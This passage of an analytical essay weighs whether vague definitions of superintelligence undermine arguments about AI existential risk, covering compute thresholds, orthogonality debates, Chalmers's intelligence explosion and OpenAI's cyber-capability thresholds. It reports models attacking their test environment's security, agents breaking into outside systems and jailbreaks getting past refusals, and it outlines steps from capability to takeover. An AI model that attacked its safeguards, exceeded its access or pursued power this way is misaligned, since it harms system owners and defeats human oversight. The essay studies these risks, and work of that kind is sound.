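The comparison with people gives the wrong answer about danger for the virus designer and the office assistant, and the computing threshold gives the right answer only for the first system. Most of these examples are deliberately difficult. Among systems built in similar ways, those with more training are usually more capable, so computing power is a better guide to danger in practice than it is here.

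The test of dangerous ability is right in every row only because the table assumes we already know whether each system has that ability. With a real system, evaluators would have to judge this from partial evidence, as developers already do when they set danger thresholds for their own models. Evaluators also need a system to test, which is a problem for a ban on development because a system might become dangerous before its developers finish it. Evaluators can test it at intervals during training, but before training starts, the planned computing power is much easier to check than the abilities that will result.

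This makes computing power a reasonable way to decide which systems to examine, but not which to ban. A weather-forecasting system that exceeded the threshold by accident would lose some time to unnecessary tests, whereas a ban would destroy a useful product. S. 2938 takes roughly this approach. Its threshold determines which systems count as advanced, and under a provision reproduced on Congress.wiki, test results would help Congress judge whether AI could reach superintelligence or escape human oversight.

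The threshold would still miss the virus designer. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked in 2025, partly dealt with this. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, it set the reporting threshold at 10²³ operations, a thousandth of its general threshold.

Evaluators will often be unable to say whether a system is dangerous enough to ban, and then the result depends on who has to prove what. To convict someone of building a superintelligence, prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the system met the definition. The Sanders bill also requires developers of advanced AI to get the new department's approval before releasing a system to the public. If the department approved only systems that developers had shown to be safe, a system could be kept off the market even when the evidence was too inconclusive to convict its builders.

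## Whether a vague target defeats the argument

A criminal law needs a definition that a court can apply, but an argument can survive some vagueness. Old age has no exact starting point, but people who live long enough still reach it. *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) defends the idea of an intelligence explosion by arguing that intelligence only has to exist in the "normal fuzzy way that all concepts exist". In *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017), Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues parodied objections to superintelligence with seven arguments that no machine could ever be larger than a human. "Larger" might mean taller, heavier or bulkier, but a container ship is larger than a person in all three senses.

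A vague word is a bigger problem when its meaning changes partway through an argument. Strong people can carry pianos, and Magnus Carlsen is a strong chess player, but it doesn't follow that he can carry a piano. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the word "intelligence" changes meaning in this way in the standard argument that superintelligence could cause human extinction.

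### One word with two meanings

They reduce the case to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

Müller and Cannon accept the premise about control and the premise about goals (the orthogonality thesis), but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The premise about control concerns general intelligence, the broad ability that people have, because Bostrom defines a superintelligence by comparing it with people in virtually all domains. The premise about goals concerns instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to a given goal. With the meanings marked, the argument becomes:

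1. AI with superhuman *general* intelligence is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of *instrumental* intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, AI with superhuman *general and instrumental* intelligence poses an existential risk for humanity.

The conclusion no longer follows, because the premises don't establish which goals a mind with general intelligence could have. One might reply that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon answer that the premise about goals would then apply only to the instrumental part of such a mind, and the rest of the mind might rule some goals out.

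The obvious repair is to use one meaning throughout, but they think each way of doing this makes one of the premises doubtful.

| Meaning of "intelligence" | Would the AI be out of control? | Could it have any goal? | Müller and Cannon's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General for control, instrumental for goals | Yes | Yes | The conclusion doesn't follow |
| General throughout | Yes | Doubtful | The premise about goals fails |
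| Instrumental throughout | Doubtful | Yes | The premise about control fails |

### General intelligence throughout

People can reflect on their goals and change them. Someone brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could ask whether this was worth doing, and stop. Müller and Cannon expect a machine that greatly outperforms people to be able to do the same. To keep the orthogonality thesis, they say, its defenders would have to show one of four things about intelligent agents:

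- They can't reflect on their goals.
- They can, but they wouldn't.
- They would reflect, but never revise their goals as a result.
- They would revise their goals, but not act on the new ones.

Müller and Cannon think that each of these conflicts with the fact that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

However, this fact shows only that a general intelligence can change its goals, not that every one would. They also take the orthogonality thesis to deny any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals, which is a stronger claim than Bostrom's. When they discussed the paper with readers online, they said the thesis, as they read it, rules out an agent even considering whether a world full of pleasure is better than one full of pain. One reader replied that agents can consider any question without the answer affecting what they want.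 This reply seems right, and it removes much of the apparent conflict between general intelligence and strange goals.

The mathematician Häggström considers all four possibilities in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He rejects the first because a superintelligence by definition can do any thinking that people can. He rejects the last because he uses "goal" to mean whatever an AI acts to achieve. He doesn't know how often a superintelligence would reflect on its final goals, and thinks this may depend on its design. But he expects it to revise them rarely or never, except in special situations.

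His main reason is the one Bostrom gave, that a paperclip maximizer would decide whether to switch its goal to preserving ecosystems based on which goal leads to more paperclips.

A paperclip maximizer might still change its goal under pressure. In Häggström's example, a more powerful AI threatens to destroy the maximizer and every paperclip it finds unless the maximizer adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. It promises to maintain 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximizer complies. The maximizer agrees because this leads to more paperclips than refusing.

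The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that stopped making paperclips for this reason would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its real goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found something worthier to do.

This answer protects his claim from any counterexample but also makes it less informative. If no machine that changes its mind counts as having had a fixed final goal, we still need to know how many real machines would have such a goal. Häggström admits that his answer is a little circular, because it assumes that stable final goals of this kind are possible. In their online discussion, Müller and Cannon said that people who rely on instrumental intelligence should give a more detailed account of it that fits the machines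 developers are building. This demand is reasonable because the preferences of today's language models can change with the writing task.

### Instrumental intelligence throughout

If "intelligence" means only skill at finding ways to achieve goals, the premise about goals holds, but Müller and Cannon question the premise about control. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, is far better than people at chess and Go, and it threatens nobody. A chess program has no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to infer that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that seizing more computers would improve its play.

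Müller and Cannon describe this as moving to a wider "frame", the set of things a system treats as relevant to its problem. They consider this ability an important feature of general intelligence. They ask why a chess program that could widen its frame enough to think about power stations and human opponents couldn't widen it further and think about whether winning at chess matters.

They illustrate the problem with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary, massively improved Go program. They say the standard argument assumes that the program could have some thoughts but not others. These are some of their examples, slightly reworded.

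| Thoughts the program is supposed to have | Thoughts it is supposed not to have |
| --- | --- |
| If someone turns me off, I can't win | Some things matter more than my winning |
| I could rob a bank and bribe my opponent | Winning by better play is more honourable than bribery |
| Killing everyone would improve my chances | Killing everyone is bad, other things being equal |

Häggström replies that having a thought could mean either considering whether it is true or concluding that it is. A superintelligence could consider everything in the table. But greater intelligence should make it less likely to accept false claims, such as "the moon is made of green cheese". To an agent that cares only about winning at Go, "bad" means "leads to fewer wins". It would therefore correctly conclude that killing everyone isn't bad, if doing so didn't reduce its wins.

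This reply depends on reading "bad" as "bad for the agent's goal", which a moral realist would reject. But a simpler reason to separate the columns is that the thoughts on the left are about what would happen, while those on the right are about what matters. The reservoir computer considers a wider range of plans when it thinks of damming the next valley, but it still scores them by the same rule.

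One of Müller and Cannon's own examples works the same way. They contrast a foot soldier, who follows orders, with a general, who decides which battles matter and may withdraw from one to win the war. The general considers a much wider frame than the soldier, but she still wants to win the war. Some generals also ask whether the war is just, but a general could be excellent at commanding an army without asking.

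*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that intelligence and values are more closely connected. It calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because evolved intelligence is full of values from the start, since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is plausible for animals, but the values needn't include concern for anyone else. A tiger has learned a lot that helps it flourish, but it still isn't safe to live with. An AI that learned mainly what helped it survive might be more dangerous than one whose only goal was to make paperclips.

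### Where reflection might lead

Müller and Cannon consider whether relativism could defend the orthogonality thesis. If no goal is better than any other, reflection can't lead a superintelligence to a better one. But then, they say, people who warn about extinction could call it a risk only by their own ethics, and couldn't discuss it with someone who welcomed it. Häggström calls this a straw man. He is very sceptical about moral facts but says he discusses ethics almost every day. People can also regard their own deaths as a risk without first settling the nature of morality.

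Häggström accepts that most of his reply would fail if there were moral facts that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and obey. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts it is true but doesn't think anyone can rule it out.

Even this might not protect us. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't endorse that view. They add that people who warn about AI have not regretfully accepted it either, but Häggström points to a passage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that comes close. Bostrom considers a moral AI that would replace us with something happier, and suggests a compromise in which it gets almost the entire accessible universe while people keep the Milky Way.

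Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong with a possibility between "any goal" and "the one true goal", in which a system's goals change as it reflects until it reaches one of several stable ones. Suppose there were five stable goals, and only two were safe for people. The orthogonality thesis would be false, because a highly intelligent system couldn't keep just any goal. But the danger would remain, and developers would have to start the system with a goal that led to one of the two safe ones.

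In their online discussion, Müller and Cannon said they could be described as assuming that the results of reflection aren't random. This assumption isn't enough to make us safe, since a system might reliably arrive at one of the three dangerous goals.

Häggström treats the Tall Order as a reason to lower the estimate of the risk, not to dismiss the risk. Suppose there is a 20% chance that moral reflection would make any superintelligence safe, and a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wouldn't. The total risk is then 12%. These numbers are invented, but Häggström's own estimate of the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years is roughly 10%.

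### An argument without the word "intelligence"

The case for worrying about AI can be made with weaker premises than those in Müller and Cannon's reconstruction. Tarsney, for instance, takes the orthogonality thesis to say roughly that being very good at means-ends reasoning doesn't guarantee any particular final goal, such as human welfare. The premise about control can also be weaker. One reader told Müller and Cannon that most people who worry about AI think a superintelligence *could* be out of human control, not that it would be. They agreed that certainty might not be required and that the argument would then take a different form.

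Here is one version with both changes:

1. People may build an AI that is so good at achieving goals in the real world that they can't control it.
2. Neither this skill nor the way people build the AI guarantees that it will give weight to human welfare.
3. Therefore, people may build an AI that they can't control and that gives no weight to human welfare.

The word "intelligence" doesn't appear, so its meaning can't change. But accepting the second premise takes evidence about how developers train AI.

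The resulting conclusion is weaker. It includes no probability and no claim that the AI would do anything harmful. To predict a catastrophe, we would also need the strong claim about instrumental convergence that Thorstad disputes. Müller and Cannon's two-premise reconstruction omits this claim, which is one of the most disputed parts of the case.

Their objection is therefore a good reason to stop using "intelligence" loosely, but it doesn't refute the more careful version of the argument. They are also more modest than their paper's abstract might suggest. They allow that they may be wrong or may have missed another argument, and they told readers that they weren't denying the risk.

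### Growth in one ability at a time

"So good at achieving goals in the real world" is still vague. The philosopher David Chalmers restates the argument for an intelligence explosion in terms of particular abilities instead of general ability. In *The Singularity* (2010), he begins with a single scale of intelligence, on which a superintelligence is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He then shows that the argument doesn't need this scale.

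He replaces intelligence with two abilities. *G* is an ability that helps a system build better systems, such as programming. *H* is an ability that we care about for other reasons, such as some kind of scientific reasoning. He makes three assumptions:

1. A system with more *G* is at least proportionately better at building systems with *G*.
2. People can build a system with more *G* than they have.
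3. A large enough increase in *G* will always produce some increase in *H*.

If all three hold, each system can build a better successor, and *G* and *H* both keep growing unless something intervenes. For example, if each generation is 10% better at programming than the last, the 49th will be more than 100 times as good as the system that started the process. But if the gains shrink by half each time, to 5%, 2.5% and so on, the total improvement will never exceed about 21%. Chalmers considers proportionate gains the most crucial assumption. But he thinks the most likely obstacle is that people or machines won't want to build the next system or will prevent others from doing so.

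This version keeps the idea of runaway growth without requiring anyone to determine when a machine reaches human level. In principle, the process could begin with a system whose overall ability was far below ours. The argument still compares machines with people, because the second assumption requires a system to exceed our own *G*. But being better than people at programming is easier to define than being better than them at everything.

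The argument no longer guarantees that a system would improve at everything. Chalmers says we would have to ask separately whether an explosion in *G* would increase the capacity to do science, create weapons, take over the world, bring about world peace or be happy. Programming ability might grow enormously while the ability to persuade people hardly improved. He adds that a great programmer might still build another system that was persuasive, so even a weak connection between abilities could be enough.

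Whether growth counts as explosive can also depend on the scale. Scores of 10, 100 and 1,000 rise tenfold each time, but their logarithms are 1, 2 and 3, which look like steady progress. A claim of explosive growth means more when it refers to something specific, such as how many security flaws a system can find in a day.

Chalmers's restatement also doesn't specify what values the resulting systems would have. He discusses those separately, and expects them to depend partly on whether people copy human brains or design something new.

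### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

Developers can also avoid the human level by asking whether a system can do some particular dangerous thing. OpenAI does this in its Preparedness Framework, which sets a threshold called Critical for cybersecurity. A model crosses it by meeting either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human intervention.
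- Given only a broad goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking well-protected targets and carry out the whole attack.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classed Astra as Critical, the first model to be classed this way.

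Astra had scored 100% on a test of developing attacks from known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the result might have been contaminated, for example because the model had seen the answers in training. So OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that weren't publicly known. In work led by experts, it also found a way to run commands on a computer when a well-protected browser opened a malicious file, and a way to give an ordinary user account full control of an operating system.

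This still leaves room for dispute. OpenAI doesn't specify how many systems count as "many", and its main published examples involve one browser and one operating system. OpenAI also wrote the threshold and judged its own model. But experts can check whether an attack works, which is much easier than deciding whether Astra matches a typical human. A company can also act before it is sure, as OpenAI did when it delayed parts of Astra's development and release while strengthening its protections.

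A threshold like this still covers the worry that a system could do great harm and that people might fail to control it. It also applies whatever the system's goals are. OpenAI says it has to guard against criminals who use Astra and against unauthorised actions by Astra itself. Those unauthorised actions could come from indifference, malice or a badly specified goal.

A threshold for hacking ability doesn't support the claim about extinction. A system could be very good at breaking into computers and poor at almost everything else, and even a disastrous cyberattack would fall far short of ending humanity. The threshold also doesn't measure how likely a system is to misuse its ability. OpenAI tested this separately by giving models very hard or impossible tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack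 them in 56% of tests, while the more capable Astra never did.

Setting thresholds for other dangerous abilities would restore more of the original claim. But as with the test in the Sanders bill, a system that crossed them all might still be unable to combine those abilities into a takeover.

### From good results to power over people

Bostrom's comparison with gorillas is meant to show how intelligence leads to power. A sceptic can fairly ask which features of the relationship between people and gorillas would also hold between machines and people, and how anyone knows. Replying that the machine would be much smarter doesn't answer the question, because the sceptic is asking what being smarter would allow the machine to do.

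Several steps separate good test results from power over people. The system would have to:

- perform well outside the tests
- pursue an aim consistently as circumstances change
- gain access to money, computers, factories or weapons
- keep that access when people try to take it back

None of these steps requires the machine to be conscious or to fear death. But each needs its own evidence, and the comparison with gorillas provides very little. An unarmed person alone in a forest has almost no power over a gorilla, however clever that person is. People dominate gorillas because there are billions of us, we cooperate, and we inherit tools from earlier generations. So the comparison is most worrying for an AI that can run as many cooperating copies of itself, with access to our tools.

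There is now some evidence that an AI's performance can lead to power. Astra's ability to exploit unknown flaws could give it access to computers, and other OpenAI agents had already broken into an outside company's systems during a test. Keeping control of those systems while their owners and the police tried to recover them would be a further step.

The sceptic can't reasonably insist on seeing every step of a takeover demonstrated before anyone takes precautions, because a complete demonstration would be a takeover. But asking for the steps makes a warning more useful, because people could intervene at each one, for example by limiting which computers an AI can reach.

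### Vague promises and vague reassurances

If the lack of a definition of "superintelligence" is a reason to dismiss predictions of doom, it is equally a reason to dismiss promises that superintelligence will end disease and poverty. Chalmers's question about how abilities are connected also applies to both. He thinks an explosion in design ability would more plausibly improve science than happiness, though he considers neither result obvious.

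Vagueness also weakens reassurances, because if nobody can say what human-level AI is, "AI is nowhere near human level" is a poor reason to feel safe. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that even the most capable systems may sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks, and that such errors don't by themselves show a lack of outstanding general intelligence. Conversely, an excellent IQ test score doesn't show that a system has broad abilities. Miscounting the letters in a word or winning a mathematics medal is therefore weak evidence of how much danger a chatbot poses.

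Müller and Cannon's argument has a similar difficulty. They suggest that intelligence may run along a continuum, from purely instrumental intelligence to intelligence that can reflect on any goal. But they don't say at what point on it a system could escape our control, or at what point it would start to question its goals. If it could escape first, we might be in danger from a system that was general enough to defeat us but not yet reflective enough to reconsider its goals.

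OpenAI describes Astra's safety more vaguely than it describes the danger. It gives two written conditions for the Critical threshold, but it says its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm without saying how small a risk is sufficient. It does report that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests where people or programs tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve therefore got past Astra's own refusals, and OpenAI relies on other safeguards to stop those.

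Promises, warnings and reassurances about AI are easier to judge when they are specific. People might never agree on whether AI had surpassed us by 2035. But they could check whether an AI had designed a drug that halved deaths from a particular cancer, or whether a model had failed to break into a given system after 1,000 hours with a stated set of tools.

Until then, a promise and a warning can be equally vague without being equally urgent. Müller and Cannon found no sound argument that AI threatens our existence, but they still think the possible loss is large enough to justify investigating the risk. If the promises are true, people would die during the wait from diseases that AI could have cured. But a civilisation that waited could still get most of the benefits later, and it might have no second chance if it lost control of AI.
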